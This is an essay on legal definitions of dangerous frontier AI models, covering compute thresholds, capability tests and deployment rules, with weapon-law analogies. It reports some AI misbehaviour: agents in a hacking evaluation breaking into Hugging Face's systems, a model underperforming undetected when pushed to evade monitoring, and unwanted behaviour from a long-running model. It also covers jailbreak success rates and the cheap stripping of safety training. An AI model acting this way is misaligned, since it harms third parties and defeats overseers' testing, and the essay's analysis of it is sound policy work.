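*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sharply criticises compute lines, partly over what to count. When legislators first wrote these rules, about 99 per cent of a model's training compute went into pre-training. By mid-2025 industry observers estimated that post-training used 10 to 20 per cent of the total, and they expected its share to grow. Training runs also crash, and the developer then has to go back to a saved copy and repeat some of the work. It is also unclear whether the compute used to produce synthetic data should count towards the model that wrote the data or the model that learned from it.

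The 200-billion-parameter model shows how much these choices matter. Suppose post-training takes a fifth of the combined total, crashes force the developer to repeat a third of the main run, and a larger model wrote 5 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. If the larger model is dense and has a trillion parameters, writing those tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 10^25 operations in all.

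| What the count includes | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Plus post-training | 2.25 × 10^25 |
| Plus repeated work after crashes | 2.85 × 10^25 |
| Plus the writing of synthetic data | 3.85 × 10^25 |

The model's total training compute more than doubles, but it stays above the EU's line and far below California's. To pass California's line of 10^26 operations, post-training would have to use more than four times as much compute as the main run.

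Counting post-training can push a model close to the line over it. With half the text, the same design needs 9 × 10^24 operations for its main run, just under the EU's line. If post-training makes up a fifth of the total, the total is 1.125 × 10^25, just over the line. A model that needs ten times the compute would be in the same position in California. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to stay just below whichever line applies, and regulators to respond with burdensome audits. They also fear that states with identical wording will count compute differently, so that a model triggers special duties in one state but not in another.

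Careful drafting can remove most of these problems. The Commission's guidelines include an annex on how to count training compute, and the states could adopt something similar. They would have to decide, for instance, whether to count operations that are lost in a crash and have to be repeated. The Commission's approach probably excludes the lost operations, since they contribute nothing to the final parameters.

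Continual learning is a harder problem. If a model keeps updating its weights while customers use it, its training compute grows every day, and it could cross the line long after release without any noticeable change in ability. Counting this compute would eventually put almost every popular model over the line, but ignoring it would exempt a growing part of how models learn.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add a case in which a developer uses a covered model to discover a better design, then uses that design to train a new model with little compute. The covered model contributes to the new model's ability, but its training compute does not count toward the new model's total. A rule that also counted the compute used to discover a design would be hard to defend, so a compute line will miss such models.

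### Small models that reason

Compute lines can also rank models wrongly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan are almost certain that SB 1047 would not have covered o1-mini. A few months later its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

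Research published by Microsoft suggests that o1-mini has about 100 billion parameters, although Ball and Ramakrishnan caution that the figure may be wrong. Training a dense model of that size on the same 15 trillion tokens as the earlier example would take 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's line.

Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they run longer before answering. This extra computation happens when a customer asks a question, and no law in the table counts it. A user can also divide a job among dozens of small models running at once. In terms of the BB-gun case, computing time is a missing part that anyone with money can buy.

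The EU's guidelines partly address small models derived from large ones. At least when deciding whether a distilled model (one trained on a larger model's output) is a general-purpose model, officials add the larger model's compute to its own, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The state laws count modifications to an existing model, but a distilled model usually has new weights and its own training run, so its compute count would probably start from zero.

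o1-mini shows that a model trained with less compute can be better than one trained with more at skills that matter for hacking, but not that a model below 10^26 could cause a catastrophe. Ball and Ramakrishnan say only that such models may well have "somewhat dangerous capabilities". They also acknowledge that the most powerful models will probably exceed any line that legislators draw now, so a line would miss fewer dangerous models but catch more harmless ones.

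### Whether a rough filter is enough

Defenders of compute lines can accept much of this. SB 1047's supporters mostly described 10^26 as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4, and Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". On this view, the line only decides which developers must examine their models more closely, and that examination can correct the line's mistakes. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say they don't object to using a proxy, because the law uses proxies all the time, and that nobody has devised a better one based on a property of models.

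The argument that a compute line is only a first filter works well for harmless models above the line, since their developers just lose some time and publish a document. It works badly for dangerous models below the line, because nobody has to take the closer look that would reveal the mistake. California only encourages developers to report serious incidents involving models below the line.

If the line is meant to be a filter, it should be low and the first duties light. By that standard the EU has the better line, and it can also reach models below it. But its duties are more demanding, since providers of models above 10^25 operations must assess and reduce systemic risks. The states have light duties but a high line. Combining the EU's line with California's reporting rules would make a better filter than either approach, although it would cover more companies and the line would still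 need raising as training runs grow.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies. Their sample statute covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general AI. It would have covered OpenAI, and therefore o1-mini, regardless of that model's training compute. It would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. It would miss a small company with a cheap and dangerous model, and they admit they have no very good answer for a world with many such companies.

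They also mention a compromise in which all of a developer's risky activities would be regulated once it has one model above 10^26 operations. This looks like the easiest fix to SB 53, which currently requires plans for managing catastrophic risk only for a developer's frontier models. Extending that requirement to the developer's smaller models would take a few words and no new measurement.

### The nearest weapon rule

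The state laws' compute line most resembles the rule that a firearm is a deadly weapon whether loaded or unloaded. A Colorado prosecutor proves that the object is a firearm and need not show what it could have done that day, and a California official similarly proves that the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train a general model. Safeguards, like ammunition, don't affect the classification. A model that refuses dangerous requests and a copy retrained to accept them are in the same class, and nobody has to decide whether a model is "capable" of harm while its safeguards are in place.

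But a firearm belongs to its class because of the feature that causes injury, while training compute describes how a model was made. Classing a model by compute is like classing a knife by the hours a smith spent making it. Bullock and colleagues describe compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be misleading. For example, o1-mini was more capable than its compute suggested, and a very capable model that a company keeps in a sealed laboratory may pose less risk than its capability suggests.

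Because training compute is such an indirect proxy, it is also easier to design around. A gun that uses compressed air instead of gunpowder falls outside Texas's firearm class, but it is usually weaker. A developer can leave California's class by spending less on training and more on the model's thinking time, and the model may lose little ability. This is a reason to keep the penalties modest, as the states have done. Illinois and New York can demand at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, with no prison term.

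The compute line also applies earlier than any weapon rule. A firearm has to exist before anyone can be guilty of having one, but SB 53 covers a person who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute, so a developer can have legal duties because of a model it has not finished. The developer's intention therefore counts under SB 53, whereas the judges in *Montez* gave no weight to a gun maker's intention.

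## Setting a fixed line by tested capability

A drafter who doubts that training compute is a good proxy for capability can base the rule on capability itself. The largest developers already do this in their safety policies. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes all three as defining capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on deployment. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily and can change them at any time, but no legislature has yet written anything as detailed.

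### From a harm to a threshold

Writing a capability threshold takes six steps. The drafter names a harm, describes the ability that would enable it, chooses tests for that ability, decides how hard testers must try to draw it out, sets a pass mark, and attaches duties to models that pass.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers the first two steps closely for biological and chemical weapons. The harm behind its higher threshold is a new weapon that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, or more. The ability is that of a scarce expert, and a model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Anthropic explains in the notes that the small number might be hundreds, that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from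 top universities, and that "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing that year matters because, if testers compared each model with the one before it, every model might add only a little help and none would ever cross the line.

A lower threshold in the same policy covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that already exist.

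OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which is enough for a model to reach "Critical", the company's highest threshold for hacking. A model meets the first if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, known as zero-day exploits, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It meets the second if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

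The EU's AI Act is much vaguer. Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which officials judge using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The article names no particular harm or skill because the Act defines these capabilities relative to the most advanced models. Nobody needs to update a relative line. But a model that could help a small group grow a dangerous pathogen will be just as dangerous in five years, when it may be far behind the frontier. Article 51 therefore suits a legislature that wants to watch the newest models but is a poor fit for one worried about pathogens.

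In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, Bullock and colleagues suggest describing a model's abilities in general terms in the statute and putting specific criteria in regulations if an agency will have to change them often.

### Testing Astra

In September 2026 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and the company's account of the rating shows how the later steps work in practice.

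Toh and Jain rank the available evidence by accuracy and cost. Training compute is the cheapest and least accurate, benchmarks come next, and tests designed for a specific dangerous ability are the most accurate and most expensive. OpenAI began with the benchmark ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and Astra scored 100 per cent.

That score did not settle whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and ExploitBench uses known ones. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data. Its staff therefore built a new set of tasks from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. These flaws had become public only between June and August. Astra succeeded in running its own code far more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6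 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the sealed-off area where web pages run, and issued commands to the underlying computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account complete control. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra met the threshold.

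The conclusion looks right, but OpenAI reached it by judgement, since no score settled the question. The first condition requires exploits in "many" systems, and the published examples come from a browser and an operating system. This vagueness does little harm in a company's own policy, because the same people write and apply it, and OpenAI resolved the doubt against its own commercial interest. If a statute with million-dollar penalties used the same wording, a developer's lawyers would want to know how many systems count as "many".

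Anthropic's experience suggests that these questions are hard to answer with a list of tests written in advance. The company dropped its prespecified tests in October 2024 because such tests "may miss emerging risks" or be stricter than the danger warrants, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. The company still says in its current policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a serious concern for anyone who hopes to put a pass mark in a statute, because Anthropic has been working on the problem since 2023 and has good reason to want a clear answer.

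OpenAI's handling of Astra also shows how to allocate the burden of proof. In early August, with only preliminary results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on the model until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required. The firm rating followed on 1 September. Anthropic's 2024 revision had similarly required an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from a threshold.

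Both companies' policies call for precautions when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, whereas in a Massachusetts criminal trial, doubt about whether the kitchen knife was dangerous helps the defendant. If a statute required the regulator to prove that a model had a dangerous ability before any duty applied, testing would lose much of its value, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

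### A threshold about a company

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress reached double its previous rate and automated research was probably the cause.

The policy gives an example in which, in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Progress is then 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold over two normal years. Doubling the rate means making the 81-fold gain in one year.

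Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had to decide, for example, whether a large speedup in research from AI tools would count if other factors slowed research enough to keep overall progress level. It decided that this would not count.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November, which seem to contradict each other about the threshold. In the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In an amended prospectus for investors, it said that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

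Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, because the policy covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects. But the second statement classifies the company's trajectory and establishes nothing definite about any model that a regulator could test. Such a measure may well be useful, though it belongs with the entity-based triggers that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour. A drafter who put it into a definition of "dangerous model" would have trouble saying which model the definition covered.

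### How hard the testers must try

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave up too soon. OpenAI says Astra can attack well-protected systems if it has "the right tools and access". A hypothetical model might find a serious weakness in an encryption scheme, but only after a skilled researcher had worked with it for two weeks and spent $80,000 on computing.

A tester who gave the same model an afternoon and $500 would very likely report that it could not break the scheme. That report would describe the test accurately but mislead readers about what the model can do. A finding that a model lacks an ability therefore means little unless the tester also reports the time, money, tools and human help the model was given.

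One condition of OpenAI's threshold requires a model to work "without human intervention". The attack on the encryption scheme would not meet that condition, however serious the result, because a researcher took part. But criminals can also guide a model, so a statute aimed at misuse should let testers do the same.

No tester can try everything, so the rule needs some limit on effort. Anthropic's first policy included fixed figures, such as using 1 per cent of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold safety buffer. In 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods can go out of date. The newer rule is also better for a drafter, because the threshold already specifies the adversary. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold concerns people with basic technical training, who might have a few thousand dollars, and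 its higher one concerns teams with millions. The same model can therefore need a much larger testing budget for the higher threshold, and $80,000 would be too much for the lower one and perhaps too little for the higher.

This flexibility gives a developer room to underestimate its adversaries. Ramakrishnan worries that liability may lead a company to avoid looking too hard for risks. The same worry applies here, because a developer that tests half-heartedly stays below the line. A statute could reduce the temptation to do so by requiring the developer to disclose what it spent on testing and what help its testers had. A regulator could then judge whether a low result came from a weak model or a weak test without rerunning all the tests.

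Trying harder to bring out dangerous behaviour in tests also carries risks. Earlier in 2026, AI agents taking a hacking evaluation, ExploitGym, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. A law that requires developers to bring out a model's most dangerous behaviour should also require them to contain the model while they do so.

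### The ceiling or the floor

A model's ceiling is the most it can achieve with a great deal of effort, such as breaking the encryption scheme in the example. Its floor is what it achieves on every try, including on slightly different versions of a task. The two can be far apart, so a drafter has to decide which one to base a legal line on.

Suppose a model succeeds at writing a certain exploit in one attempt out of five. Measured by its floor, it can't do the task, since the chance of ten successes in a row is about one in ten million. But a criminal needs only one success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

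1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

or 89 per cent. The criminal runs each exploit, sees whether it works and throws away the failures. For misuse of this sort the ceiling is the right measure.

This reasoning assumes that an attacker can make attempts quickly and easily and can tell when one has worked. Someone growing a pathogen, however, may lose weeks to a mistake and not know which step went wrong. If a procedure has 20 steps and a model's advice is right 97 per cent of the time at each, a person who follows all of it has only about a 54 per cent chance of making no errors. Testers of biological skill should therefore look at whether a novice can finish the whole procedure with the model's help, since a high score on separate questions could overstate the danger.

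State weapon definitions differ in much the same way. Texas uses "capable", which is close to a ceiling, while Wisconsin uses "likely", which is nearer to a floor. A rifle that jams one time in seven still belongs in any sensible class of dangerous weapons, so "capable" is the better word for a line that marks out dangerous models, provided the rule also fixes how much effort counts.

A model's worst results matter more when someone relies on the model or its protections, because a safeguard has to work every time. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each disguised request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who sent 20 would succeed at least once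 about 83 per cent of the time. The real figure will differ, because similar prompts tend to fail together and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including programs that screen conversations. Even so, a regulator should judge safeguards by their worst results, although it should judge a model's dangerous abilities by its best.

### With the safeguards on or off

Safeguards also raise the question of which version of a model to test. The judges in *Adame* disagreed over whether a BB gun without pellets was capable of serious harm. A model with safeguards poses a similar problem in reverse, because it becomes dangerous when somebody removes them.

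Executive Order 14110 counted a model as dangerous even if its developer had added safeguards. The main reason for such a rule is that people can often remove the safeguards, as experiments collected by Toh and Jain show. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with about a hundred training examples. Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless data could also weaken a model's safety behaviour. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of a published model reveals little about the altered copies that follow. These experiments used older models, and newer safeguards may be harder to remove, but anyone who claims this for an open-weight model should have to demonstrate it.

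A second reason applies even when nobody can access the weights. If only models in the dangerous class had to have safeguards, and good safeguards took a model out of that class, a developer would be free to remove them as soon as it had installed them. Removing them would put the model back in the class and restore the duty. Such a circular definition is almost impossible to enforce.

Safeguards aimed at customers also don't address some other dangers. The developer's own staff may work with a less restricted version. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the separate programs that screen requests. The model may also take harmful actions that nobody requested, and OpenAI notes that this can happen during internal development as well as after release.

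The case against the executive order's approach is that it classes a model by what it could do in a condition most people will never encounter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers largely control how easily people can misuse their systems, through the protections they build and how carefully they test them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was not writing about legal definitions, but his point applies to them. If the law ignores safeguards, a careful developer's model falls in the same class as a careless one's, and neither developer gains anything by spending more on protection. The California Supreme Court objected to similar speculation in the butter-knife case, where it refused to count the harm that B.M. could have done by using the knife differently.

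This objection is sound when the class carries a penalty, as it did for B.M., but much weaker when the class only triggers an inquiry into safeguards. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a workable example of the second arrangement. The company rated the model Critical on its abilities, and better safeguards could not change that rating. It then considered the safeguards separately and decided that they reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on 3 September. Astra's published test results reflect the access given to members of Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives fuller hacking abilities to people who defend computer systems, not the ordinary product.

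The duties attached to a high rating can still be burdensome. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features at first. OpenAI warned that its monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A law that copied this arrangement would impose these burdens on every model above the line, so the line should be high enough to exclude models with merely useful skills.

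Developers of closed-weight models can simply switch off the safeguards for testing. For open-weight models, testers should try to strip the safeguards out, and Toh and Jain think the test that matters is whether the safeguards survive hostile retraining. The executive order covered models that someone could "easily" modify. A regulator could make "easily" more exact by setting a cost limit, so that a model counts as capable if someone could restore the ability for less than, say, $10,000.

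### Dangers nobody thought to test

A threshold covers only harms that its drafter foresaw. Anthropic's policy covers three broad categories of weapons and research risk, as well as the danger of a model sabotaging its users, but a model could prove dangerous in some other way.

Open-ended testing is a partial answer. Astra's two unreported flaws turned up in an exercise built around other flaws, and experts who can follow up a surprise will find more than a fixed list of questions would. Bullock and colleagues describe a legal answer, an "epistemic element", which is a part of the definition that depends on how well regulators understand a model. US chemicals law already has something like this. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and a company needs permission to make anything not on it. A frontier model could similarly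 stay in the regulated class until officials understood it well enough to remove it.

It is hard to decide which models count as unfamiliar, and Bullock and colleagues admit that this would need either a proxy or an official with the power to classify models. Training compute may be the most practical proxy. When the executive order set its line at 10^26 operations, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 or fewer, so the line covered only models larger than any that had been studied. Compute is a fairly good sign that a model is unfamiliar, though it is a poor measure of any particular danger.

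Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, object more broadly to testing models in isolation, because risk also depends on a company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and harm can occur even if a model never reaches the public. They want outside auditors to examine the whole company and to state the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse when those assumptions fail. A result can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Capability tests would still be necessary under their scheme, but an earlier result would not settle a dispute about a later version of the model.

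Models may also suspect that they are being tested and hold back, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A model that fails a test may therefore be concealing an ability, but one that produces a working exploit must have it. A pass should be enough to put a model in the dangerous class, while a fail should count only as one piece of evidence for leaving it out, alongside its training compute, the performance of similar models and the effort the testers made.

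Who runs the tests also matters. Toh and Jain recommend independent evaluators, since developers can act quickly but nobody has checked their results, while legislators' thresholds have authority but are coarse and slow to set. Brundage and colleagues agree that companies should not be "checking their own homework" and want auditors to choose their own measures. But of the four levels of assurance they describe, the two highest are not yet feasible, and at the lower levels auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. For now, an outside tester can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than anyone can confirm that it lacks one.

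## Classing a model by how it is deployed

A capability test gives the same result wherever a model is deployed. The hypothetical model that broke an encryption scheme could do so in a sealed laboratory or on a public website, but it would be far more dangerous on the website, where anyone could use it. A rule based on deployment can account for that difference.

Engineers judge most other machines by how they are deployed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout and speed limits. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Work on frontier AI is typically "upstream" and concerns dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A general-purpose model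 isn't built for one setting, so anyone drafting a downstream rule for it has to say which parts of its context of use count.

### What a deployment test can measure

Six features are worth writing into a rule. The first is access, meaning who can send the model requests. That may be a dozen researchers, customers whose identity the company has checked, or anyone with an email address. How much each person can use the model also matters. The attack on the encryption scheme took $80,000 of computing, so nobody could have carried it out through an account capped at $20 a month.

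A model's tools determine what it can act on. In a plain chat window it can only write text for a person to read, but with a command line, a browser or a payment account it can change things itself. Live internet access should count separately because it lets the model act on every website that accepts form submissions, and nobody can list those sites in advance.

Autonomy is how much a model does between one human approval and the next, which a drafter can express in steps, hours or money spent. OpenAI learned how much autonomy matters from a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The model's persistence made it useful but also gave it more chances to do something unwanted. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. They paused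 access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring between a user and the model's full abilities. A rule should also require a record of who can switch them off, since companies loosen them for some trusted customers.

A deployment's subject area is the work it is for, such as answering questions about deliveries or assessing loans. It helps a regulator estimate how much harm an ordinary mistake will do, but it is a poor guide to what a determined criminal could get from the same model.

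Finally, the weights may be closed or open. Once they are open, the developer no longer controls any of the other five.

The drafter then has to combine these features. Two separate questions would work better than a points system, which would let a company offset live internet access with a harmless subject area even though the model would still be on the internet. Harm can happen in two ways, so one question should cover the risk that someone with access gets a dangerous ability out of the model, which depends mostly on access, safeguards and weights. The other should cover the risk that the model does damage nobody requested, which depends mostly on tools, internet access and autonomy. The worse of the two answers should decide the class.

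### One model in four places

Suppose the encryption-breaking model is also the 200-billion-parameter model from the compute example. Wherever it runs, its training compute is above the EU's threshold and below California's, and its tested abilities are the same.

A furniture shop uses the model to answer customers' questions about deliveries. A bank uses it to score loan applications, which an employee then approves or rejects. A security company has it attack clients' networks overnight, with their consent, and report the flaws in the morning. The company has turned off the refusals that would interfere with this work. In the fourth case, the developer publishes the model's weights.

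| Deployment | Access and weights | Tools and autonomy | Safeguards | On the EU's list of high-risk uses? | Danger of misuse or unintended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture shop | Any customer, with a small limit on use; closed | Looks up orders; one reply at a time | All on | No | Low |
| Bank | Loan staff; closed | Reads customer files; a person decides | All on | Yes | Low |
| Security company | Twenty vetted staff; closed | Command line and live internet; runs all night | Hacking refusals off | No | High |
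| Published weights | Everyone; open | Whatever the user adds | The user can remove them | No, until someone puts it to a listed use | High |

The last two columns are nearly opposite. Under a list of high-risk uses, only the bank's deployment needs special care. That makes sense if the aim is to keep people from unfairly losing loans, but not if it is to keep someone from breaking the encryption. Both columns class the model "by deployment", so a legislator who asks for a deployment test without saying which harm it should prevent could get either.

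A deployment can also change class without any change to the model. If the furniture shop connects its assistant to the refund system and lets it issue refunds unsupervised, the assistant can then give away the shop's money.

### Lists of high-risk uses

The EU's list, Annex III of the AI Act, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as examples software that scores exams, sorts job applicants' CVs or rates people's credit. A system in one of these areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a listed use can legally become its "provider" and take on the heavier duties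 of that role.

In weapons-law terms, Annex III of the EU AI Act is a per se rule about uses, much like Wisconsin's clause on strangulation. Officials have to show that a company uses software to sort CVs, but not that the software treated any applicant badly.

The duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The amendment dates from 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would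 follow. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

Colorado's experience was similar. Its 2024 AI law never took effect, and a narrower one, SB 26-189, replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated systems that materially influence decisions such as whether to grant a loan. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) explains that banks will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes.

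Under Colorado's revised law, a bank must disclose its use of AI even if all its decisions were correct, because the kind of decision triggers the duty, as it does in Annex III. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the revision as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

Lists of high-risk uses are easy to apply in advance, since a bank knows whether it is scoring loans. They also suit harms that occur one decision at a time, where the person affected can complain. They do much less to stop a criminal from misusing a chatbot, and the "high-risk environments" in Newsom's veto message have the same weakness.

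### Bans on intended misuse

Texas took a different approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which has been in force since 1 January 2026. An early draft resembled Colorado's 2024 law, but the version that passed mostly forbids developing or deploying AI with intent to incite suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Statistics showing that a system treats a protected group worse are not enough by themselves to prove intent to discriminate. Only the attorney general can enforce these bans, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. Each violation that the company cannot fix carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

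TRAIGA is stricter about intent than Texas's weapons law, under which an intended threat is enough. The attorney general must show that the company intended the forbidden result, roughly the test that Joe Moreno tried and failed to add to the deadly-weapon definition in 1999. TRAIGA therefore doesn't cover companies that deploy a dangerous system carelessly, just as Moreno's test would not have covered drunk drivers. It also protects developers when someone else misuses their systems.

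None of the four deployments in the table would break the Texas law, not even publishing weights that anyone could use to break encryption. Another difficulty with the law, as with the birthday knife in *Wynton W.*, is that there is seldom any evidence of purpose before someone acts on it.

The EU also bans some practices, and does not always require intent. Its ban on manipulative AI covers systems that distort people's behaviour in a seriously harmful way, even if that was not the objective. The newest of its nine bans, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026. An intent requirement protects innocent companies, which is a good reason to include one in a ban with large fines, but a rule meant to prevent accidents cannot depend on intent.

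### Conditions on access

The third kind of rule sets conditions on who may use a system, for what, and under whose supervision. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act largely leave these choices to the developers of frontier models, some of whom set such conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and one of its managers told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release. In August the federal government briefed selected companies on a framework for voluntary review of new models, but the companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models.

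Utah has gone further by approving a pilot in October 2026 in which Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and after that checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

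This arrangement involves nearly all the variables. It fixes the subject area, limits the AI to a few possible actions and increases its autonomy in steps, a method that a mixed rule could also use. The legal terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla and the state's licensing division. The permission lasts twelve months and covers only what Nolla described in its proposal. Nolla must monitor the system, and may not disclaim liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output or advertise the permission as a state endorsement.

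The pilot is too new for anyone to know whether the AI prescribes well, but the rule is well designed for its purpose. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3 per cent, because at that rate 100 prescriptions in a row would be free of serious error about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). After 500 prescriptions with no serious error, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough when a typical error means sore skin, but it would be useless as evidence about a catastrophe that must not happen even once in a million uses. A drafter who copies the stages should also state what error rate would stop a company from moving to the next one.

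Utah could write such a narrow permission, covering one company and subject to conditions, because prescribing without a licence was already illegal. Most things that people do with a general-purpose model, such as writing code or asking about chemistry, need no licence, so there is no general prohibition to which the state could grant an exception. To use Utah's method for frontier models, lawmakers would first have to create that prohibition and decide which models it covers.

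### The argument for regulating use

Many people would nonetheless regulate only what people do with models. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who hurts another person with a hammer, but lawmakers "don't create a separate legal regime to dictate how hammers are made". The firm adds that rules on model development would burden small companies without making fraudsters more likely to be punished. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), compares AI to web browsers, calculators and word processors. He argues that the makers of these tools cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse them, and that if makers were liable for misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build them. Howard would regulate applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

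The hammer is on the Massachusetts court's list of objects that are not dangerous per se, so comparing a model to a hammer assumes the point in dispute. By contrast, lawmakers regulate the making of explosives separately and require a federal licence for it. The argument about small companies is better, and is a good reason to keep compliance costs low below the frontier.

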